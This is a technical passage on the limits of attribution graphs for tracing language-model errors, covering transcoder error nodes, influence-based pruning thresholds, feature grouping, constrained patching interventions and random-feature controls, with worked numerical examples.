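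Lin and colleagues do not report replacement or completeness scores for these graphs, or how much of the model's attention the units capture. These measurements would be especially useful because reconstruction error led Kamath and colleagues to abandon a similar combination. The new units also raise the question of mechanistic faithfulness again. Lorsa could reproduce an attention layer's output while using a different computation to determine where to attend, and a researcher would then find the wrong explanation for why the model attended to the wrong token.

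*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) changes the model instead of training a substitute for its attention. The method adds a gate to every connection between two tokens in every head. Each gate opens with a probability that depends on the query and key, and further training closes as many gates as possible while holding the model's prediction loss near a target.

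| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Attention connections still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

For the 64-token passages used to train GPT-2, 0.22% would mean fewer than ten connections per head in a whole passage. The circuits for particular tasks needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components. Draye and colleagues also built attribution graphs with cross-layer transcoders. In an ordinary model, a single edge between features can pass through dozens of attention components, but the sparse models have so few that identifying the heads responsible becomes practical.

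Training a model further to make its attention sparse makes it easier to find which head moved the information, but explaining why that head's gate opened would still require analyzing the query and key. The further training also produces a different model from the one that made the original error, so a researcher would first have to check that the sparse model makes the same mistake. Even then, it might do so by attending to different words.

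## What error nodes and pruning remove from the graph

Freezing attention hides why the model moved information between tokens. An attribution graph also has gaps in its account of the MLPs, which it is meant to explain. Error nodes represent the part of the MLP outputs that the transcoder failed to reproduce, and pruning removes features that seem to matter little for the answer. If the model's mistake began in that unreproduced part or in a pruned feature, a researcher who follows the graph backwards may stop too early or settle on the wrong step.

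### What the transcoder fails to reproduce

Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoders had normalized reconstruction errors of about 11.5% for 18L and 21.7% for Haiku. If these are squared errors, like the training loss, the part of a typical MLP output that the transcoder misses has about a third of the output's norm in 18L and nearly half in Haiku.

The size of the error depends partly on the sparsity penalty the researchers chose. A weaker penalty would let more features be active, which would improve the reconstruction but make the graphs larger. The researchers aimed to keep the average number of active features per token in the low hundreds because early tests suggested that this gave interpretable graphs. Some of the error also arises because even 30 million features are too few to give every concept in the model its own feature.

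A graph has one error node for each layer and token position, so a 20-token prompt in 18L produces 340 of them. Each combines everything the transcoder missed at that point. When a path traced back through the graph ends at an error node, the researcher knows where the contribution entered the residual stream, but not what it represents or what caused it. The MLP at that layer may have introduced the error, or it may have correctly processed a faulty input from an earlier layer.

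Error nodes can also hide the importance of features that appear in the graph. Suppose an early feature drives a computation that the transcoder misses, and that computation drives a later feature. The graph shows the second link as an edge from an error node but omits the first, so the early feature seems less important than it is.

Haiku refused a harmful request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. In the graph for this prompt, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the features behind the refusal came from. This didn't surprise them, because the prompt was unlike most of the text the transcoder was trained on.

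One might also expect a model to make more mistakes on unusual prompts, so graphs may be least complete where researchers most want to use them. The published averages can't confirm this or rule it out, because Ameisen and colleagues computed them on 260 short passages and included only tokens that the underlying model had predicted correctly.

### Adding up influence along every path

To decide which nodes matter, researchers need to count indirect effects as well as direct ones. Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of each edge weight and divide it by the total going into the same target, so that every node's inputs add up to 1. Each entry in the resulting matrix $\mathbf{A}$ (bold to distinguish it from feature A in the earlier small graph) is the share of one node's input that comes directly from another.

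Multiplying $\mathbf{A}$ by itself gives the influence along paths of two edges, multiplying again gives paths of three edges, and so on. The sum is the influence matrix:

$$\mathbf{B}=\mathbf{A}+\mathbf{A}^2+\mathbf{A}^3+\cdots=(\mathbf{I}-\mathbf{A})^{-1}-\mathbf{I},$$

where $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. Edges only run forwards, so the series eventually ends. The longest path in the small graph has three edges, which means that $\mathbf{A}^4$ is already zero.

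The table shows the shares for that graph and each node's total influence on the logit.

| Source | Share of feature A's input | Share of feature B's input | Share of the logit's input | Total influence on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 0.80 | 0.25 | – | 0.65 |
| Error node | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| Feature A | – | 0.60 | 0.125 | 0.58 |
| Feature B | – | – | 0.75 | 0.75 |

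Feature B has only a direct edge, so its influence is 0.75. Feature A has a direct share of 0.125 and an indirect share of 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 through B, for a total of 0.575. The embedding acts through both features, so its influence is 0.80 × 0.575 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.65. The same calculation gives 0.35 for the error node.

When a graph has several candidate answers, the method scores a node by its average influence on their logits, weighted by each answer's probability. If the model gives the wrong band a probability of 60% and the right answer, "Oasis", 5%, a node that mainly affects the "Oasis" logit will score low, even if it explains why the model didn't choose it. Building the graph from the difference between the two logits avoids this problem.

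### The replacement and completeness scores

All influence on the logit starts at nodes without inputs, which in the small graph are the embedding and the error node. The replacement score is the share that starts at input tokens, here 0.65. The other 0.35 starts at the error node and can't be traced further back in the graph.

Partial explanations count for more in the completeness score. The score is the average share of a node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence. The shares are 0.80 for feature A, 0.85 for feature B and 0.875 for the logit. If the logit has a weight of 1, the completeness score is 0.85.

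The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because missing input compounds along a path. If every node gets 80% of its input from tokens and features, 64% of the influence survives two steps and 41% survives four. In a graph for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which should continue with "telephone", completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, whose paths are usually longer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. An error at the start of a long chain is therefore harder to trace than the completeness score suggests.

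Completeness and replacement scores don't follow directly from reconstruction error. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compared graphs from three kinds of sparse autoencoder on 300 conversations. The kind with the highest scores had a slightly larger reconstruction error on individual tokens (0.167) than one with lower scores (0.162). How much an error matters may depend on whether it lies on the path to the answer, as well as on its size.

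### How pruning can remove a step

Ameisen and colleagues prune a graph's nodes first, then its edges. They rank the nodes by influence and keep the highest-ranked until their scores add up to a chosen fraction of the total. They prune the edges between the remaining nodes in a similar way, scoring each edge by its share of the target node's input times the target node's influence. The default thresholds, 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges, typically leave about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges. The researchers describe these thresholds as arbitrary, chosen by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read.

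In the small graph, the four influence scores add up to 2.325. The total exceeds 1 because a path through several nodes counts towards the score of each. Feature B accounts for 32% of this total, B and the embedding together for 60%, and these two plus feature A for 85%. The published pseudocode keeps a node only if the cumulative share, including that node, stays within the threshold. A threshold of 0.8 removes feature A, while 0.9 keeps it. Both thresholds remove the error node, and the logit stays because it is the target.

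Removing feature A lowers the replacement score from 0.65 to 0.19. The scores for a pruned graph count removed nodes as error, so the only remaining path from the prompt runs from the embedding through feature B to the logit, with a strength of 0.25 × 0.75. Completeness falls less, from 0.85 to 0.54. In this example, a threshold of 0.8 preserves less than a third of the influence that was traceable to the prompt, not 80% of it.

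The pruned graph also misrepresents what remains. Before ranking the edges, the pseudocode rescales each remaining node's inputs to add up to 1 again, so the embedding, which supplied only a quarter of feature B's input, now looks like its only source. In the Boardwalk question, a researcher might conclude that the word "Boardwalk" directly activates a feature for Manchester bands, and never check whether the error arose in the intermediate step.

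This outcome depends on how the rule treats the node that crosses the threshold. The same pseudocode keeps the edge that crosses the threshold, and if it did the same for nodes, feature A would survive at 0.8. A graph with only four ranked nodes exaggerates the problem. In a graph with thousands, one extra node would hardly change the scores, but it could still determine whether a particular step appears.

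### The trade-off in a real graph

Ameisen and colleagues published four versions of a graph for an acronym prompt, pruned with different node thresholds.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.8 removes 181 nodes, about three quarters of the total, and lowers completeness by 0.17. Lowering it again to 0.7 removes only 28 more nodes but lowers completeness by another 0.12, so the average drop per removed node is over four times as large. The default of 0.8 is a reasonable compromise for an overview. It is less suitable for claiming that a step is absent, because the step may be among the pruned nodes.

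The same threshold can also keep quite different fractions of the features in different graphs. *DifFRACT* applied the default thresholds separately to the image and text parts of an image generator. In the image part, a few features carried much of the influence, so a small fraction of the features was enough to reach 80% of it. The text part needed a larger fraction because influence was more evenly spread.

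For long prompts, even the graph before pruning may be incomplete. To save computing time, the researchers can repeatedly select the most influential nodes found so far, compute their inputs, and stop after a fixed number of nodes. They count nodes whose inputs they haven't computed as error. A trail can therefore end at a feature whose inputs were never computed, even though the transcoder could have explained them.

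Pruning can also break a graph into pieces. For this reason, Tan and colleagues extract a connected part of their graphs of benchmark failures after pruning the connections between each pair of layers separately. If pruning cuts a weak but necessary link, everything before that link is lost too, which may include the origin of the error.

### Inhibition and cancellation

The influence matrix ignores signs, so a feature that lowers the wrong answer's logit by 2 gets the same direct score as one that raises it by 2. The same problem affects longer paths. A path through two inhibitory edges raises the logit because it suppresses something that was lowering the logit, while a path through one inhibitory and one excitatory edge lowers it. The matrix treats both as positive influence. A researcher can recover the signs from the original edge weights, but a high influence score alone doesn't show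 whether a node caused the error or worked against it.

Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative. That would remove all inhibition from the scores, including any direct suppression of the right answer. *Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* proposes a statistical rule for choosing edges and criticises improvised pruning for ignoring inhibitory edges, cutting paths, and keeping components that fail when researchers intervene on them.

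Cancellation between inputs can make an error node look less important than it is. Suppose a feature receives 10 from one source, −9 from another and 1 from an error node. The error node supplies only 5% of the input when signs are ignored, so the completeness score would count 95% of this feature's input as explained. But the error node supplies half of the preactivation, which is 2. If the feature's threshold is 1.5, removing the error node's contribution would switch the feature off.

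None of these calculations cover features that inhibition has silenced completely, such as Haiku's "can't answer" features in the Karpathy question, because the default graph doesn't include them.

### What manual grouping leaves out

Researchers often reduce a graph much further by grouping features into supernodes. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, measured how much of a graph this can lose. They compared their automatic grouping with a manual one published on Neuronpedia, using Gemma 2 2B and the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

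| Grouping | Features | Supernodes | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Manual | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

In the manual version, a chain containing only grouped features accounts for just 30% of the influence on the answer, but the diagram may still show the most informative part of the computation. To test this, Birardi and Paulo tried to change the model's answer from each of the other 49 state capitals to Austin. They succeeded for 40 states using the automatic groups for Dallas, Texas and Austin, and for 38 using the manual ones. The groups for the other states were automatic in both tests, so the results only partially compare manual and automatic grouping. They suggest that a small group of features can control an answer without accounting for most of how the model normally produces it.

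Ameisen and colleagues don't calculate scores for their simplified diagrams, because these often omit uninteresting but necessary parts. Leaving those parts out is sensible when explaining an interesting mechanism, but when investigating an error, one of them may be what failed. For example, if a model treats a date as a subtraction problem, the first feature to suspect would be one that recognises maths problems.

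Grouping also compensates for features that are too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also tended to become less general as the transcoder grew. One role may therefore be divided among many features, each with little influence. Pruning ranks features before anyone has grouped them, so it could remove several that would matter as a group.

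It is also hard to tell whether two errors share an origin when their graphs contain different features for the same concept. A researcher might group both sets of features under one label, but the match would then depend partly on the researcher's judgement.

### Different rankings keep different features

Features can also be ranked by measures other than influence. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) compared several methods on cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Gradient-based rankings performed differently when few features were kept, but similarly at about 400. The paper concentrates on circuits of at most 200 features because people can read them, and the choice of ranking matters more at that size.

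Most features had no measurable effect when the researchers switched them off one at a time. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any effect, so the method could rank the rest only at random. The paper attributes the lack of effect to redundancy in the transcoders. A feature that has no effect when removed alone may still be part of the computation if other features can compensate for its removal.

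Some methods search for the smallest set of nodes that still gives the right output. Such a search could select nodes that happen to give that output together once everything else is removed, even if they play different roles in the full model. Pruning by influence avoids this risk because it ranks nodes by influence instead, but any mistakes in the graph's edges carry over into the ranking.

Pruning also affects summaries of the error nodes. *CodeCircuit* prunes its graphs at a node threshold of 0.8, then adds up the influence of the remaining error nodes as a proxy for unexplained computation. Pruning removes weaker error nodes and some features, and the sum excludes both, so it will tend to understate how much of the computation the final graph leaves unexplained.

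### How often a graph is informative

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method succeeds on about a quarter of prompts, but they say this rate is hard to quantify precisely. The rate depends on what they found satisfying and on which prompts they chose, so it doesn't mean the method can trace a quarter of all errors. Even in the successful cases, they believe they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

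A mechanism's absence from a graph is therefore hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme in about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, Claude 3.5 Haiku may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words.

They apply the same caution to safety audits, where they would treat a failure to find a problem as only very modest evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a suspected step has a 50% chance of existing, and a graph would reveal it 25% of the time if it did. Finding nothing would then lower the probability that the step exists from 50% to about 43%. The 25% is only an illustration, because the estimate above doesn't measure this rate.

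### What to report about thresholds

Anyone who claims to have found the origin of an error should state the node and edge thresholds, how the method treated negative weights, and any limit on the number of nodes whose inputs it computed. Birardi and Paulo do much of this. They give a node threshold of 0.8, an edge threshold of 0.85, a cap of 5,000 features, and a further selection of features that account for 95% of the influence. They acknowledge that they didn't test how sensitive their results are to the separate thresholds that assign features to groups.

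An analysis should report both graph scores for the full graph, the pruned graph and the final diagram, since each stage can remove a different part of the explanation. These scores are averages over a whole graph, so the inputs to the node where the mistake seems to start need a separate check. If 40% of that node's input comes from error nodes or removed features, the mistake may have started earlier in the graph.

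The most useful check is to repeat the pruning with looser thresholds, such as 0.9 and 0.95, and see whether an earlier step appears. In the small graph, feature B looks like the first step after the prompt at a threshold of 0.8, but raising the threshold to 0.9 shows an earlier step, feature A, that is worth examining.

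## What interventions confirm about the real model

Loosening the pruning threshold brings feature A back into the small graph, but even the full graph describes only the local replacement model. To find out whether A affects the underlying model's answer, a researcher has to change A in that model and see whether the answer changes.

The graph predicts that ablating A (setting it to zero) will lower the logit from 4.0 to 1.7, as long as B stays above its threshold. Reversing A's sign should lower the logit to 0. A's input to B would change from 1.2 to −1.2, giving B a preactivation of −0.4 and switching it off. A's direct contribution to the logit would change from 0.5 to −0.5 and cancel the 0.5 from the error node.

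The underlying model may contain no single unit that matches feature A, so researchers change the model's MLP outputs by the amount the transcoder attributes to A. This takes some care with a cross-layer feature because it writes to several layers.

### Why adding a feature at every layer counts it twice

Ameisen and colleagues warn that intervening on a feature by adding a multiple of its decoder vector at each layer it writes to, as the model runs, can count the feature's effect twice. Suppose the MLP in layer 2 writes 1.0 in some direction, and the MLP in layer 3 reads that output and writes another 1.0 in the same direction. A cross-layer transcoder can represent both contributions with one feature.

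To remove the feature, a researcher subtracts 1.0 at layer 2. The MLP in layer 3 then has nothing to amplify, so it writes nothing. But the researcher still subtracts another 1.0 at layer 3, which leaves the residual stream at −1.0 instead of 0. This discrepancy can grow over further layers.

Constrained patching avoids this. The researcher records the MLP outputs on the original prompt, chooses a range of layers, and calculates a new output for each layer $\ell$ in that range:

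$$\tilde y_\ell = y_\ell + (M-1)\,z_s\,d_s^{\ell}.$$

Here $y_\ell$ is the recorded output, $z_s$ is the feature's original activity, and $d_s^{\ell}$ is its decoder vector for that layer. $M$ is the steering factor, so 0 removes the feature and −1 reverses its sign. The experiment holds the MLPs in the range at these calculated outputs, while later MLPs respond as usual. In the example, both MLP outputs become 0, as they should. The experiment also fixes attention patterns, so it misses any effect that depends on changes in those patterns.

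If the intervention range ends too early, the experiment leaves out part of what the feature writes. But if the range covers every remaining layer, no MLP can respond, so the experiment doesn't test how the model reacts.

Iterative patching instead recomputes the features inside the range, so changing one feature can alter another even if both lie within it. At the end of the range, the researcher puts the resulting residual stream back into the underlying model. This captures indirect effects within the range, but only as the replacement model predicts them. Errors can also accumulate because the method repeatedly encodes and decodes features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore consider constrained patching more suitable for testing a graph.

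### Which part of the result tests the graph

Suppose that A writes only to layers before the one where B reads the stream, and that the patching range covers exactly those layers. Setting A to zero must then lower B's preactivation by 1.2, because the experiment repeats the calculation that produced that figure, passing A's decoder vectors through the frozen attention patterns to B's encoder vector. (The amount is exact only if normalization stays fixed too.) Ameisen and colleagues say this effect on B comes "for free". A's direct contribution to the logit disappears for the same reason.

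The later MLPs' behavior is less certain. If they respond to the change as the graph predicts, B's contribution to the logit falls from 3.0 to 1.2, and the logit falls to 1.7. If they write the same outputs as before, the logit falls only to 3.5. So 0.5 of the predicted drop of 2.3 is nearly certain in advance, and only the other 1.8 tests whether the later MLPs respond as predicted. We would learn almost nothing new about the underlying model from seeing only that B had weakened.

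Extending the range to include the layers where B writes its output keeps the MLPs there at their original outputs, apart from A's own contribution, so the logit should fall only to 3.5. The difference between 3.5 and 1.7 measures how much of A's effect passes through those layers.

Ameisen and colleagues applied this idea to the acronym "DAG" in 18L. In the graph, the "Analytics" features act mostly through features in layer 13 and later. The researchers therefore expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features to level off before layer 13, then shrink as the intervention range extended over the intermediate features.

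A graph also predicts what an intervention should leave roughly unchanged. When 18L completes the sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, one path starts from his name and another from the words "plays" and "sport". Suppressing either the Jordan features or the sport features had a large effect on the logit for "basketball" but a comparatively small effect on the other group of features. This result supports the claim that the paths run in parallel, and it would have been less likely if the interventions had disrupted the model generally.

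### Three checks on graphs in general

Experiments like these test paths that the researchers found interesting. Ameisen and colleagues also ran three broader checks, the first two on 20 prompts each.

| Change | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set each feature to zero in turn | Influence on the logit against the change in the model's output probabilities | Influence predicted the change better than direct edge weights, which did better than feature activity |
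| Set each feature to zero in turn | Influence between two features against the change in the later feature's activity | Spearman correlation of 0.72 |
| Perturb the residual stream at one token | Changes in whole activations in the local replacement model against those in the underlying model | Cosine similarity of about 0.8 and normalized squared error of about 0.4, one layer later |

A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree perfectly. A value of 0.72 suggests the graph is a fairly good guide to which features depend most on which others. In the three examples Ameisen and colleagues plotted, few pairs had high influence but no ablation effect, or the reverse.

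But the correlation is weak evidence about the size of an effect and no evidence about its sign. Influence scores are unsigned, so the researchers ignored whether the later feature became more or less active. Some of the agreement also follows from the experiment's design. They patched from the layer where each feature reads the residual stream to two layers later, a choice they call arbitrary. Direct effects on features that read the stream within that range were nearly certain to match the graph. A correlation computed only on more distant pairs of features would be better evidence.

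The third check is stricter because it compares the models' whole internal states. The researchers made the same change to both models by adding a random direction, adding a feature's encoder vector, or changing an earlier feature. They then subtracted the original activations from the new ones to isolate the effect of the change in each model. Attention patterns stayed fixed in both.

Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are about 37 degrees apart and have a normalized squared error of 0.4. The two averages are therefore what we would expect if the local replacement model gets the size of the change about right after one layer but its direction noticeably wrong.

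The agreement gets worse over later layers. The direction becomes gradually less accurate, while the size can become badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the size errors come from the frozen normalization denominators. Per-layer transcoders had lower squared error than cross-layer transcoders one layer after the change, but errors then built up slightly faster with the largest per-layer transcoders.

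These averages could also hide large differences between features. If cross-layer transcoders resemble the per-layer transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested, graphs may predict the effects of interventions much better for neuron features than for other features.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the third check seems at odds with their successful case studies. This may be partly because the case studies mostly test whether a group of features or an answer becomes stronger or weaker. A model can get that right while getting most of the internal state wrong.

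The decline over layers seriously limits error tracing, because a mistake may begin many layers before the output. A researcher can test a long path in shorter stretches, but each stretch has to extend beyond the first feature the change reaches, since the effect on that feature is nearly automatic.

### Steering strength, layer range and groups

Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activity to change the model's answer, because setting them to zero had too little effect. When they added features that were not active on a prompt, they often set them far above their typical activity. They describe these choices as somewhat ad hoc, and they suspect that their interventions capture each mechanism only partly, even when the features play the expected roles.

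In the acronym graph, reversing the feature that promotes an A in the second position (steering it at −1) barely changed the logit for "DAG", but steering it at −5 had an effect. This supernode contained only one feature, compared with six in the supernode for a D in the first position, and it acted on the answer indirectly. A feature may therefore still contribute to an answer even if steering it at −1 has little effect.

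Stronger steering can also make a result look better without adding evidence. In the small graph, reversing A at its normal strength switches B off and gives a predicted logit of 0. Steering A at −5 gives it an activity of −10 and a direct contribution of −2.5, which lowers the predicted logit to −2.0. Because B was already off, the further drop of 2.0 comes entirely from the direct edge and provides no evidence about the path through B.

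When choosing the layer range for an intervention, Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several end points and reported the one with the largest effect. This tends to exaggerate the effect, although they had to choose some end point and no single range captures everything a cross-layer feature does. It would be fairer to choose the range on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another, or to choose the range for control features in the same way.

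They also usually changed whole supernodes, because a single feature is often only part of one component of the mechanism and changing it alone may have little effect. A successful experiment on six features supports a claim about the group, but some of the six may have no effect. If the supposed origin of an error is one particular feature, the experiment has to test that feature separately.

Ameisen and colleagues call their validation very coarse. Ideally, a graph would predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature.

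### What random features can do

A large perturbation could change an answer just by disrupting the model, so Birardi and Paulo tested whether they could replace one answer with another in Gemma 2 2B. To change the model's answer for a state capital from Indianapolis to Saint Paul, for instance, they suppressed features for Indiana and its capital and amplified features for Minnesota and its capital. They let attention respond to the change.

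For every swap, they also built three random sets of features, each with the same number of features per layer as the labelled set but drawn from outside the groups for the relevant concepts. Another control used the features with the highest influence in the graphs, adding features until their total influence matched that of the labelled set. The table shows the share of swaps in which the model produced the intended new answer.

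| Question | Swaps | Labelled features | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled features did far better on the first three kinds of question. The painting result is weaker because the control with influential features covered only 56 of the painting swaps, and the difference between that control and the labelled features could easily be due to chance.

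The paper's figures for random features on state capitals are also hard to reconcile. Random sets succeeded 4.6% of the time at the default strength, but only 0.7% of the time when Birardi and Paulo took the best of three sets and several strengths, which should not lower the rate. Both figures are still far below 72.8%.

Suppressing the original answer was much easier. At the default settings, random features did this in 74–88% of swaps, depending on the type of question. In three of the four domains, they did it more often than the labelled features. Birardi and Paulo conclude that suppressing an answer requires only enough disruption, while producing a particular new one requires features that represent it.

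Some of that disruption probably came from amplifying other random features at the same time, by a default factor of 20. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often suppressing random features alone would remove an answer. Even so, if a wrong answer disappears after a researcher strongly steers a suspected feature, the feature may have had no special role in producing that answer.

The labelled features had an advantage in these comparisons because Birardi and Paulo could choose the best of seven combinations of concepts for each swap, such as the state and the capital without the city. They searched over the same strengths for the random features but had only three sets to choose from. With all the concepts included at the default strength, the labelled features succeeded in 31.4% of swaps between capitals and 6.7% of swaps between authors. Leaving out the fictional character's features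 in every swap raised the success rate for authors to 66.7%, so most of the gain for authors didn't require a separate choice for each swap.

A control on the Dallas question shows that the freedom to choose combinations and strengths was not enough on its own. Birardi and Paulo shuffled the labels among the features a person had chosen for the Dallas graph, then allowed the same choices. The correctly labelled features had worked for 38 of the other 49 states, but the shuffled ones worked for none.

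The design of a control can change the conclusion. In an earlier version of the Dallas experiment, the control with influential features kept the concept labels and allowed a choice among subsets based on those labels. Sets of 21 to 200 features succeeded for 63–82% of the states under that design, but the same sets succeeded for 2–12% once the labels and the choice of subsets were removed.

Two details make the successful swaps less precise as evidence about mechanism. Birardi and Paulo report adding scaled decoder vectors to the residual stream at later layers, which can count a feature's effect twice, so an intervention may be stronger than its nominal factor. Their definition of success was also generous. In one painting swap that counted as a success, the probability of "Claude" peaked at about 6% while "Georges", the original answer, still dominated. Both problems also apply to the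 controls, so they don't explain the large differences in the table.

Stronger steering didn't always help. Birardi and Paulo tried factors of 50, 100 and 200 on 80 near misses, and none became a success. At a factor of 20, the model's output in some swaps towards Oklahoma began with a fragment of computer code. Lowering the factor to 5 made 37 of 42 such swaps succeed. A failed intervention can therefore mean either that the graph was wrong or that the steering was too strong.

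### How much a successful intervention supports

The claims below are in order of how much evidence they need.

1. **The feature matters.** Changing the feature should move the answer in the predicted direction, and matched random features should not do the same. An effect near the feature's normal strength is better evidence than one that needs heavy steering.

2. **The path exists.** A later step has to change in a way that the design of the experiment did not make certain, such as the drop of 1.8 through B in the small graph. The effect should also shrink when the researcher holds the layers where B writes at their original outputs. Other computations in those layers could still carry the effect, so this is better evidence for a route through the layers than for B itself.

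3. **The path produced the error.** The path has to make the difference between the wrong answer and the right one at its normal strength, and correcting its earliest faulty step should produce the right answer. In the Boardwalk question, removing the wrong name isn't enough if the model still doesn't say "Oasis". A convincing correction would also fix the same error on other prompts without spoiling answers that were already right.
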